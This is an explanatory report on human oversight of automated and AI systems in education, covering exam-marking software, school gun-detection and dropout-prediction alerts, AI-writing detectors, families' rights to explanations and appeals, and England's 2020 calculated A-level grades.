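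A more convincing reply is to change what the rules require. Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that people can oversee it, before they rely on human oversight as a safeguard. An exam board could readily produce this evidence because it has thousands of scripts, as well as mark schemes and senior examiners who can agree on a fair mark. It could publish the software's error rate, the share of errors reviewers catch and the number of errors it expects to remain, next to the same figures for human marking. Green's objection is stronger for admissions and school discipline, where such evidence is harder to produce because there may be no agreed right answer against which to plant an error.

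Proper review may also take up the time that the software was bought to save. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* describes a trial of AI marking that the sector body Jisc supported in UK universities and colleges. It reports that keeping a person involved was more complex than expected and might mean that academics save no time. An institution that needs the savings will be tempted to shorten the review while making the same public promise about it.

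### Who takes the blame for a missed error

The term "moral crumple zone" comes from Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of automation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

An examiner who reviews automated marks can easily end up taking the blame for the system's errors. If examiners check 20,000 marks and miss 300 of the 600 errors, each of those 300 wrong marks has an examiner's name next to it. A parent who complains will hear that a qualified person approved the mark, but may never hear about the board that allowed one minute per script or the company that supplied the software.

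One reply to Elish is that somebody has to answer for a mark, and a named examiner is better than nobody. Examiners may also take more care when they know their names are on a decision. Elish's point is compatible with this, as long as examiners' responsibility matches their control. An examiner who approved a script without opening it is at fault, but a subtle error missed after six hours of checking near-perfect marks is mostly due to bad job design.

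Planted errors can help show whether mistakes get through because of the review process or because of an individual reviewer. If nine reviewers in ten miss one kind of error under normal working conditions, the board should change the software, the screen or the time allowed, and take responsibility for the errors of that kind that got through. If nine in ten catch it and one person repeatedly misses it, that person probably needs training or different work. The board has to decide how it will respond to the results before the first test, and tell its reviewers. Otherwise they may reasonably suspect that it is collecting evidence against them, and start changing marks to be safe.

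## Acting on an automated alert or prediction about a student

An alert or prediction is a claim about a student, for example that he is carrying a gun or is likely to drop out. Most of the harm or benefit comes from what people do in response. The same false alarm can lead to a glance at a camera image or to a visit from armed police. A mark, by contrast, is already an outcome, so correcting it in time repairs most of the damage. Before acting on an alert or prediction, staff need to know how likely it is to be right and what their response would do to the student if it is wrong.

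### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose a school district has 10,000 students, and 20 of them are seriously planning to hurt themselves or somebody else. Its monitoring software flags 90% of these students and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. This gives 18 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 15% of the alerts are right.

The vendor could still truthfully call the software 99% accurate, because it classifies nearly all of the other students correctly. Software that never flagged anybody would be 99.8% accurate. A district should therefore ask a different question, namely what share of the alerts are right:

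share of alerts that are right = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of students who are real cases, s is the share of real cases that the software flags, and f is the share of other students whom it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on how common the problem is.

| 10,000 students or essays | Real cases | True alerts | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
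| Rare threat, 1% of the rest wrongly flagged | 20 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Rare threat, 0.1% of the rest wrongly flagged | 20 | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| Common problem, 1% of the rest wrongly flagged | 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |

An alert that is right only 15% of the time is still useful, because it raises the chance that a given student is a real case from 0.2% to 15%. That is a good reason for a counsellor to talk to the student today, but not to suspend him. Staff who dismiss dozens of false alarms in a row may also start to dismiss true ones, which is the reverse of automation bias.

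### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

The public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use a program called Omnilert to search camera images for guns. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff in the central office immediately review each alert. They notify the police if they validate it, and nothing more should happen if they cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only for their information.

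On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He had just eaten a bag of crisps and put the empty bag in his pocket. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police officers then pulled up, pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the bag. The district gives this timeline:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sent an alert.
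- **7:05–7:06 p.m.** The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a school safety official from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because school hours were over.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

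The reviewers reached the right decision within two minutes, but the principal did not know. The Baltimore Banner reports the findings of an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. Someone doing this on a phone can easily overlook a later text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

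One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the police, but officers still came. By then the alert had become a report of a person with a weapon, which sounds much more certain than an unconfirmed image. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers at the scene doubting the alert. The police department defended its response.

The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police, so a principal who calls the police about an unconfirmed alert will nearly always be wrong. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts (15 did in this case), have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Officials said administrators had received training in person before the system went live, but they had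 no attendance logs to prove it.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the alert, because the software analyzes objects and movement, not race. But software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, and the district would have to compare false alarm rates by race to check for this. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which that comparison would not show.

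### When a life may be at risk

If an alert about a gun is right, people may have only minutes to act. People can also die if a district misses a threat. A student wounded in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert, and Gadget Review's *AI School Gun Detection System Failed to Spot Armed Student* reports that the company's software did not detect the gunman's weapon. Reviewers can check only the alerts they receive, so staff should not treat the lack of an alert as evidence that a school is safe.

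A school should act before it is certain if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. This is the case when

p > c ÷ (b + c)

where p is the probability that the alert is right, b is the harm that acting would prevent if it is right, and c is the harm that acting would do if it is wrong. Suppose a message suggests that a student is thinking about suicide. If failing to talk to a student in danger is 50 times as bad as having an awkward conversation with one who is fine, a counsellor should talk to the student whenever p is above about 2%. Nobody can measure b and c precisely, but in this case the answer is clear even if the estimates are far off.

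The calculation is harder for an armed response. It could save several lives if the gun is real, but if the alert is wrong, it puts an innocent student in front of officers who expect a gunman. Checking the image first is worthwhile if it takes only a minute or two, as it did in Baltimore County. In the meantime, staff can keep other students away from the area. Anyone who has good reason to call the police before the review is finished should say that the alert is unconfirmed.

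Urgency can justify protecting people before anyone has heard the student, as *Goss v. Lopez* allows, but it can't justify punishing the student.

### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

A dropout prediction is rarely urgent, so staff have time to check it. Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) launched the Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that the system gave pupils a score from 0 to 100, based on their attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results, as well as their school and demographic background. A score of 60 meant that 60% of similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on time. The system labelled pupils "high risk" if their score was below 78.5 even after adding a margin of error.

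Because the threshold was so high, many of these pupils were likely to graduate anyway. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that just under 70% of high-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 97% of low-risk pupils. The system therefore ranked pupils quite well, but a teacher who read "high risk" as "will drop out" would have been wrong about more than two pupils in three. The state called the score "a starting point for inquiry", but educators told The Markup that they had received little training on how the system made its predictions, and students described the label as stigmatising and discouraging (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023).

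The same investigation reported that, in an internal state analysis from 2021, the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students. Perdomo and colleagues found a disparity that seems to be in the opposite direction. Among students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, white students had scores of around 35 and non-white students had scores of around 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would help white students before non-white students who were equally at risk.

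Both findings can be true because there are two ways to calculate a false alarm rate. Suppose a state labels 40 of 100 Black pupils and 5 of 100 white pupils as high risk.

| | Black pupils | White pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 40 | 5 |
| Labelled high risk but graduated | 24 | 4 |
| All graduates | 75 | 94 |
| Share of labels that were wrong | 60% | 80% |
| Share of graduates who had been labelled | 32% | 4% |

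In this example, a label is more likely to be right if the pupil is Black, but Black pupils who go on to graduate are eight times as likely as other graduates to have been labelled. A school that wants to know whether its alerts treat groups fairly should calculate both rates for each group.

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the high-risk label helped. They compared pupils just above and just below the threshold for the label, whose scores were so close that chance largely decided who got it. The label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 12). The true effect could be zero, but it could also be large enough to matter, since 5 points is about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The Markup's description of this result as no effect is therefore too strong.

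The researchers suggest that the state may not have needed individual scores. They built one model that used only information about schools and districts, and another that also used information about each pupil. Of the 11% of pupils each model ranked as most at risk, 68% of those picked by the first model graduated on time, compared with 61% of those picked by the second. A state could therefore direct extra money and staff to struggling schools and stigmatise fewer pupils, but it would overlook struggling pupils in successful districts.

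Wisconsin DPI withdrew the scores from 12 October 2023 while it considered tools that would better meet schools' needs. It told schools to keep using their own data to prevent dropouts.

### Student grant investigations in the Netherlands

The Wisconsin system was meant to direct help to students, but a Dutch system used similar methods to direct suspicion. Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a higher grant, and the student finance agency, DUO, investigates whether they really live where they say. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2024) describes the process that DUO used until June 2023:

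1. An algorithm gave every recipient risk points based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, and sorted recipients into six risk categories.
2. DUO staff went through the list and decided which students to investigate.
3. An outside firm visited the student's address or questioned people in the neighbourhood.
4. DUO read the firm's report and decided whether to reclaim money and impose a fine.

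People were involved in three of the four steps, but they made the selection less fair. According to the ministry's summary of a follow-up study by Algorithm Audit, the algorithm labelled students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff then selected them for a home visit six times as often. The study found no sign that individual officials discriminated on purpose. The instructions to staff may have contributed to this gap, for example by excluding student housing from home visits. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* also examined whether the algorithm's three criteria acted as a proxy for migration background.

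The criteria were weak. The Dutch data protection authority found that they rested on "experience and common sense", according to DataGuidance. DUO had drawn random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, and a later evaluation of these samples found that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance predicted misuse to some extent, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. DUO could have discovered this years earlier if it had evaluated the process properly. After news reports in 2023, it stopped using the algorithm and began selecting students at random.

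In October 2024, a Dutch court excluded the evidence from an investigation of one student because indirect discrimination had influenced the student's selection. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled its decision. The government then decided to cancel every fine and repayment demand from 2012 to June 2023, for about 10,000 students. It accepted that some of them had misused the grant, but DUO could no longer gather other evidence to establish which ones.

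In April 2026, the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2026) accepted that the state was liable for the damage. It plans to offer €2,000 plus interest to students whom DUO penalised. It will also offer €500 to each of the roughly 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty, recognising that an investigation can harm students even if it ends in their favour. The ministry expects compensation to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and aims to finish in 2030.

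The ministry also invited students to talk about their experiences, and 83 took part. Some said they had felt defenceless and that their trust in the government had suffered. For many, the investigation had been one of their first contacts with the government. Those who took part may have had worse experiences than other students, so these conversations don't show how common the loss of trust was.

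### A contested finding from an AI-writing detector

Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, accused a first-year student, Orion Newby, of using AI to write a history essay. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* reports that Newby's professor had run the essay through the detector Turnitin, which gave it an AI score of 100%. The university held a misconduct hearing, found that Newby had broken its rules and rejected his appeal.

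Newby sued, arguing among other things that he had not had a fair opportunity to be heard. On 28 January 2026 a state judge called the finding and the rejection of the appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record, Newsday reports. The ruling concerns the university's reasons and does not prove who wrote the essay. But the professor and the people who handled the hearing and the appeal all had a chance to question the score, and they did not prevent a decision that the judge considered baseless.

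The meaning of an AI detector's score is often unclear, even when the score is 100%. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some stage, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI writing. A misconduct panel should find out which of these the vendor means before it discusses the score.

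Error rates vary widely between detectors of AI-generated writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several on academic texts written from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT. Some wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the texts, and others flagged nearly all of them. The worst detectors relied on how predictable the words were, so they often wrongly flagged writing by non-native speakers. In a frequently cited 2023 study, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers, but that result is weak evidence of how the best current products perform.

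*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two of these products, GPTZero and Pangram, on old university application essays. Both had very low false alarm rates when the researchers counted only the label "AI". GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" and accepted less confident results. A university can therefore make a good detector much less reliable by changing which results it counts.

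Since many students use AI, alerts from a good detector may usually be right, as in the last row of the first table. But that row still includes 80 false accusations. A student's risk of being falsely accused also grows with each essay. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of essays and its mistakes are independent, a student who hands in 40 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The mistakes are probably not independent, though, because a student whose natural style resembles AI writing will have the same style next time. Some students will then face repeated accusations, and a panel may mistake the repetition for proof.

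Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better technology cannot completely solve this problem. A detector that analyzes only the finished text has no information about how the student normally writes. Some people's writing resembles AI output, so a detector that catches a useful share of AI writing will also wrongly flag some of these people. This makes some false accusations unavoidable, though not necessarily frequent. One remedy the argument suggests is to compare the essay with the student's other work.

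*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) is more favourable to detectors than Garland and recommends responsible use over outright bans. It also calls for institutions to agree on a common policy, so that instructors do not each make their own rules. The two papers are close on the main practical point, since Garland opposes using a score as the only evidence and the 2026 paper also warns against relying on detector output alone.

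Even a correct detection may not show that a student cheated. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that commercial detectors often flag both an essay that AI wrote entirely and one that a student wrote and then polished with AI. If the course allows help with grammar, only the student who submitted the first essay has broken the rules.

### Handling an alert

A school can use the same basic procedure for all of these systems, though the time available will differ.

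1. **Look at the evidence behind the alert.** A trained person should examine the image, message or essay before looking at the score, and decide whether the alert is plausible.
2. **Find independent evidence.** The reviewer should look for something that the software did not use.
3. **Hear the student.** This should happen before any sanction, and the student should see the evidence.
4. **Record the decision and the reasons for it.** The record should include what the reviewer checked and what the student said.
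5. **Tell everyone who received the alert how it ended.** This includes anyone who heard about it from somebody else.

Checking alerts against independent evidence can make the confirmed ones much more reliable. In the first example, 18 alerts were true and 100 were false, so about 15% were right. If a reviewer confirms 90% of the true alerts and only 10% of the false ones, about 16 true and 10 false alerts remain, and about 62% are right. This works only if the reviewer doesn't repeat the software's mistakes. Running an essay through a second detector may add little if both look for the same features. Drafts, the document's editing history or a conversation about the essay's argument are better evidence. For a dropout prediction, the reviewer could ask a teacher who knows the pupil.

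Checking 118 alerts for half an hour each would take 59 hours, which many districts could spare. Washington's failed bill would have required a similar check before schools disciplined students based on surveillance data.

The hearing should begin with an open question such as "Can you tell me how you wrote this?", which gives a student more room to explain than "The software says you used AI." A nervous or inarticulate student may give a poor account of honest work, so a weak answer shouldn't be treated as a confession.

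The school should keep records of both dismissed and confirmed alerts, because otherwise it cannot calculate what share of alerts are right or compare that share across groups. It should keep these records out of the student's disciplinary file, where a later decision-maker could cite an old false alarm as evidence for a new alert.

A cancellation must be at least as noticeable as the alert it replaces. The Kenwood principal received both, but the alert was an eye-catching picture and the cancellation was a text message. It would be safer to change the original alert so that anyone who opens the link sees "cancelled" across the image. The school should also name the people who may call the police about an alert, and require them to confirm its status with the reviewer first, unless they can see the danger themselves. If the police are already on their way, the reviewer should phone the dispatcher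 directly.

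## Telling families about a decision and correcting a wrong one

Families can get a wrong mark or an unfair rejection corrected only if the school or exam body takes several steps in order. It has to tell them that it uses software, announce the result, explain it, accept facts that the software did not have, and give the case to a person who can change the outcome. If that person finds a mistake, the school or exam body should look for other students affected by it.

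### Notice before and after the decision

If families know about the software in advance, they can check the data it will use. From January 2027, a private university in Colorado will have to tell applicants, clearly and conspicuously, before using covered software in admissions. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026), a guide for employers, explains that a prominent public notice is enough if people can easily find it at the point of interaction. For a university, that point could be the first page of the application form.

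If the decision goes against the applicant, the university has 30 days to describe the decision and the part the software played in it. It must also explain how to ask for more information, correct personal data and request a human review.

British law covers fewer decisions, because the duty in Article 22C applies only to solely automated ones, but it also covers decisions in the student's favour. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets no deadline for providing the information, though ministers can add one by regulation. According to the draft guidance in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), organisations should tell people how to challenge a decision at the time they announce it. They also have to explain the individual outcome, including the factors that contributed to it, and not just repeat the general privacy notice.

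Under Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell them that it is doing so. Article 86 separately gives them a right to an explanation if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

| Rule | What the organisation must tell people | When |
|---|---|---|
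| AI Act, Article 26(11) | That it is using a high-risk system on them | No specific deadline |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no specific deadline |
| GDPR, Article 15 | How a solely automated decision used their data | Within one month of a request, or three in complex cases |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | What the solely automated decision was, how the organisation reached it and how to challenge it | With the decision, according to the draft guidance |
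| Colorado's act | That it uses covered software; after an adverse decision, the software's role and the person's rights | Before use, and within 30 days of the decision |

Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck (2026) point out in *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems* that when a teacher confirms a grade recommended by software, the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions will generally not apply, even if the teacher hardly checked the grade. The SCHUFA ruling may weaken that conclusion where teachers nearly always follow the software. Article 86 is more useful to the student here because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output.

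The AI Act does not say how detailed an explanation must be. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck expect that some institutions will do the minimum and others will disclose too much without making the decision any clearer. The EU has postponed the notice duty, along with others, to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it is less clear when families can rely on it.

### The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

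The most important European ruling on explanations of automated decisions began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, contradicting the assessment that led to the refusal.

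In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so that the person can give their view of the decision and contest it. A company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The court suggested it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

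If an applicant scored 38 and needed 40, a university could quite easily tell her that a B in maths instead of a C would have given her 43. If she did get a B, she would immediately see that the university had the wrong grade.

Under the ruling, companies cannot refuse all information by claiming, as they often do, that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. They must submit the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. Houston's teachers might have benefited from such a rule, since neither they nor their district could check the secret scores.

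### A useless explanation and a useful one

Suppose an exam board's software gives a student's essay zero. The board could write:

> Your essay received 0 out of 10. Our automated system uses a validated statistical model to analyse more than 200 features of each response. Your score reflects how well your essay met the assessment criteria.

The board could send this letter to every student with a zero, and none of them would learn anything from it. A better letter would be:

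> Your essay received 0 out of 10. Software gave this score, and no person has read the essay. The software found that 82% of your words matched the reading passage, and we give zero to any essay above 70%. We have attached your essay with the matching words underlined. If you think the underlining is wrong, or you want an examiner to read the essay, tell us by 14 June. We will reply within ten days. The review is free and your score cannot go down.

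A parent can check this explanation by comparing the underlined words with the passage, without knowing how the software works.

A 4 that came from a statistical model is harder to explain, because there may be no single reason for it. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck discuss the main techniques for explaining such scores. One, SHAP, estimates how much each feature of an essay contributed to the score. It treats features as independent, which can mislead when they are closely related, as the quality of an argument and its evidence are. Another, LIME, relies on random sampling and may give a different explanation each time. A third shows what change would have raised the mark, but this can encourage students to make superficial changes. Reading a coherent explanation may also lead people to believe they understand a system better than they do.

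Exam boards could avoid some of these problems by using simpler models that experts can follow. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck think such models tend to be less accurate on essays, but Williamson cites researchers who call it a myth that opaque systems are always or usually more accurate. A board would have to compare both kinds on its own essays.

If the board keeps an opaque model, it can still give the student the mark for each criterion and a sample essay that earned one mark more. It could also have an examiner comment on the essay. But it should make clear that the comments are the examiner's own opinion, because they do not explain why the software gave the essay a 4.

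### New facts and a second decision

Under the British draft guidance, people must have the chance to give their point of view and supply information that the organisation missed. For a predicted-success score, that information could be about a wrong grade or a long illness.

Essay marks can also depend on wrong facts, since the board may have lost a page or mixed up two students' scripts. Williamson notes that most exam answers in England are handwritten, so marking software would first need to convert them into digital text. If the board gives students a copy of that text, they can point out errors, such as "immoral" read as "immortal".

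The reviewer then needs all the data the software used, as well as anything the family has added. The ICO says that organisations must act on a challenge within one month, which they can extend by two months if the request is complex or the person has made several. If a student gets her results on 20 August and challenges them the same day, a reply on 20 September is within the limit, but she may already have lost her university place. A board should therefore set its own deadline by counting back from the date when somebody will use the mark.

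### Why a machine's mark is harder to appeal

When an examiner has marked an essay, a second examiner can check whether the first applied the mark scheme properly. This is harder to check when software did the marking. Ofqual warns that the explanations and evidence for an AI mark may be unreliable, unavailable or difficult to interpret. It says much more work is needed to agree what a challenge to such a mark would mean.

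One solution is to ignore the software's reasons and have an examiner mark the essay afresh. This is simple and gives the student a real human judgment. But careful examiners often disagree by a mark or two, so some appeals would raise a mark that was already reasonable, and students who did not appeal would miss that chance. A board could limit this by changing a mark only if the difference is larger than examiners' normal disagreement, but it would then leave some small errors uncorrected.

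Running the software again is a poor substitute for either kind of review. According to Williamson, older scoring engines always give the same essay the same mark, so a second run would provide no new information. A large language model may give a different mark each time, even with the settings that should make it most consistent. The supplier may also have changed the model since the exam without telling anyone.

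Suppose a language model gives an essay a 6 half the time, a 5 a quarter of the time and a 7 a quarter of the time. A student who could have the essay marked three more times and keep the best result would have a 58% chance of getting at least one 7 without improving the essay.

Williamson points out that, without further evidence, nobody could tell if an AI system had based a mark on only the first half of an answer. To investigate a complaint that this happened, a board needs to keep a record of the software's version and settings, the text it received and the mark it gave.

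Zerilli and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, argue that human decisions are about as opaque as those of AI systems, so critics hold AI to an unfair standard. Jocelyn Maclure replies that institutions are designed to make up for the weaknesses of individual people. In exams, the safeguards include examiner training and the monitoring of marks, so a student does not have to rely on one examiner's account of their own thinking. Maclure's reply seems right about exams as they are now, but it does not rule out AI marking, because an exam board could build similar safeguards around software. It would have to design them for the software's errors, which differ from those of examiners.

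An exam board in England that let a second AI system decide appeals would not comply with the current rules, because Ofqual's definition of an assessor covers the review of marking as well as marking itself. In *AI and exam marking*, Aloisi (2023), then head of research and development at the exam board AQA, refers to an earlier argument that AI could not be a good reviewer of marking even if it was accurate.

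### The scoring error in Massachusetts

In July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, saw preliminary results from the state's annual tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), and noticed that some students' scores did not fit their essays. The teacher told the principal and district leaders, and Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, but Crocker-Roberge thought it deserved a six.

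According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, the district's complaint led the state to discover a temporary technical fault in the automated scoring. The fault affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. The state described this as an average of one or two students per district, but these figures work out to nearly ten essays per district. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and ensured the affected essays were rescored. The state also rechecked scores in randomly selected batches, and said the problem was resolved in early August.

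The state already had people checking the software. *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025), a page from the state education department (DESE), explains that software first scores essays from grades 3 to 8, and people score 10% of them as a check. In grade 10, a person and the software both score every essay.

If all the wrong scores were in grades 3 to 8 and the check was random, people would have read about 140 of those essays. But these would have been mixed in with tens of thousands of others, and human scorers often disagree with software for ordinary reasons, so 140 more disagreements could easily go unnoticed in the overall figures. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% might not be enough for such important results. A larger sample would help, and the state could also look for unusual patterns, such as essays that the software scored zero and a person scored six.

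### Why appeals alone would have missed most of the errors

No family could have found the Massachusetts error in time, because full score reports usually reach families in the autumn. In 2026 the state shared preliminary results with parents earlier than usual, partly in response to feedback, according to a letter to families from the school district SEBRSD (2026). More people can now notice a strange score, but a parent who sees the result without the essay has little to compare it with.

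Suppose 5% of families with a wrong score notice it and appeal. If a fault affects 1,400 essays, about 70 students get the right score and 1,330 do not. But somebody will almost certainly report the fault, so the state has a chance to find the rest. If the fault affects only ten essays, there is a 60% chance that nobody reports it.

Appeals are therefore quite a good way to discover a common fault but a poor way to correct it. Whoever upholds an appeal should ask whether the same cause could have affected anyone else. If so, the organisation should:

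1. Find out what went wrong and when it started.
2. Identify every student whose result the fault could have changed, including those who did not complain.
3. Have people review these results, or rescore them with software that someone has tested after the repair.
4. Tell the families what happened, and correct any decision that relied on the wrong result, such as a place in a remedial class.

The organisation also has to decide what to do about marks that were too high. Lowering these marks makes them more accurate, but it can hurt students who have already made plans. It seems fairer to leave the marks alone unless another student would lose a place because of them.

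The ICO recommends monitoring how often reviewers change decisions after a challenge, since frequent changes may be a sign of a problem with the system. Organisations can also look for errors before anyone complains. The Texas Tribune reports that an annual review of scores in Texas found short answers that rigid rules had wrongly marked, and that correcting them raised the ratings of nine campuses and five districts.

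### Who asks for a review

Parents are more likely to appeal a decision if they know that software made it, understand the letter about it, have time to respond and feel comfortable questioning a school. Not all parents have these advantages. For example, a parent who reads little English may throw away the letter that explains the right to a review.

Even a perfectly fair review can increase inequality if families at some schools appeal more often than families at others. Suppose software gives wrong marks to 100 students at each of two schools, and reviewers correct 80% of the wrong marks that families challenge. If 40 of the affected families appeal at one school and five at the other, the first school is left with 68 wrong marks and the second with 96.

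The Texas figures do not show which families would have asked for rescoring, because only districts file requests. Having districts file may help a child whose parents would never have appealed, but it leaves a worried parent dependent on the district's priorities and budget. Districts pay $50 for each unsuccessful request, so a district that submits 5,000 tests and gets higher scores on a third of them would pay about $167,000. A small or poor district might submit only the tests most likely to get higher scores.

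Appeal fees discourage people from challenging every mark in the hope of a lucky second reading, and refunding the fee for successful appeals makes it seem fairer. But if an appeal has a 30% chance of success, the family has a 70% chance of losing the money, and some families can't afford that risk. In the EU, the GDPR generally prohibits organisations from charging for human review of a solely automated decision.

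A better way to limit requests is to give families enough information, including the essay and the mark scheme, to judge their chances. The ICO similarly notes that unclear explanations lead to unnecessary challenges. Organisations could also translate their letters and let families make requests by phone.

A school or exam body can review a random sample of unchallenged decisions to find out whether students whose families don't appeal are missing out on corrections. If it finds many errors at schools with few appeals, it should review more of those schools' results without waiting for families to ask.

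### Can a review on request replace an earlier one?

Williamson describes a continuing debate about whether people should review all automated decisions or only those that someone contests. Reviewing only contested decisions costs much less, gets most students their results sooner, and lets reviewers spend their time on cases where somebody has a specific complaint. Reviewers may also pay more attention to these cases than to a long series of routine approvals.

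Correcting decisions when families ask works well if families can recognise a mistake, asking is easy, and the organisation can undo the harm. It works for a student placed in the wrong maths group, provided that the school replies within a week or two, but it works badly for a suspension, which may be over by then.

Exam marks are somewhere in between. A board can correct a mark later, but many families can't tell whether an answer deserved a 5 or a 6, and the students with the least support are probably the least likely to ask for a review. Appeals can therefore supplement the referral and random sampling done before results go out, but not replace them.

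## England's calculated exam grades of 2020

In August 2020 England issued A-level grades that a statistical model had largely determined, and relied on appeals to correct the most anomalous ones. Ofqual abandoned the grades four days later. Students usually take A levels at 18, and most university offers depend on the results. Grades run from A* to E, and a U (ungraded) is a fail.

### Grades without exams

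The Education Secretary cancelled the summer exams on 18 March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. Ofqual had advised that socially distanced exams were the best option, but the government chose grades based on teachers' assessments and directed Ofqual to keep results from rising too far above those of 2019.

According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers had to supply the grade each student would most likely have achieved in each subject's exam. They also had to rank the students in each subject, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades.

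The teachers' grades were much higher than usual. Under them, 13.9% of A-level entries would have received an A*, compared with 7.7% in 2019, and 65% would have received a B or better, compared with 51%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would perform on a good day. That may be reasonable for one student, but it makes the overall results too high because in any year some students have a bad day.

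Schools also differed in how generously they graded, and there had been no time to train teachers to a common standard. If Ofqual had accepted the schools' grades unchanged, a student at a strict school could have lost a university place to an equally good student at a generous one. This was a strong reason to adjust the grades, though it left open which method to use.

### How the model calculated a grade

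The exam boards applied Ofqual's model to each subject at each school or college. Ofqual illustrates it with a school that has 35 A-level students in a subject:

1. **Past results.** From 2017 to 2019, 42.7% of the school's students in the subject got a B or better.
2. **Prior attainment.** The model compared this year's students with earlier ones by their results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. Nationally, students with the earlier group's GCSE results would have had a 38.3% chance of a B or better, and students with this year's group's results a 43.7% chance. This year's group therefore looked stronger by 5.4 percentage points. Only 89% of them had usable GCSE records, so the model added 89% of the difference, which brought the predicted share to 47.5%.
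3. **Ranking.** 47.5% of 35 students is 16.6, so the top 17 in the teachers' ranking provisionally got a B or better. The model divided up the other grades in the same way.
4. **National adjustment.** The model gave every student a notional mark based on their position within the grade. The exam boards then set national grade boundaries so that the overall results fitted a national prediction.

The second step can be written as:

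predicted share = past share + m × (expected share for this year's students − expected share for earlier students)

Here m is the proportion of students with usable GCSE records, this year or in earlier years, whichever is lower.

This calculation does not use the teachers' grades, so in an A-level class large enough for the full method, those grades mattered only through the ranking. A teacher who predicted an A for all 35 students would have got the same results as one who predicted a C for all of them, if both ranked the students in the same order.

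Senior examiners normally look at students' work before they recommend the grade boundaries, but in 2020 there was no work for them to look at.

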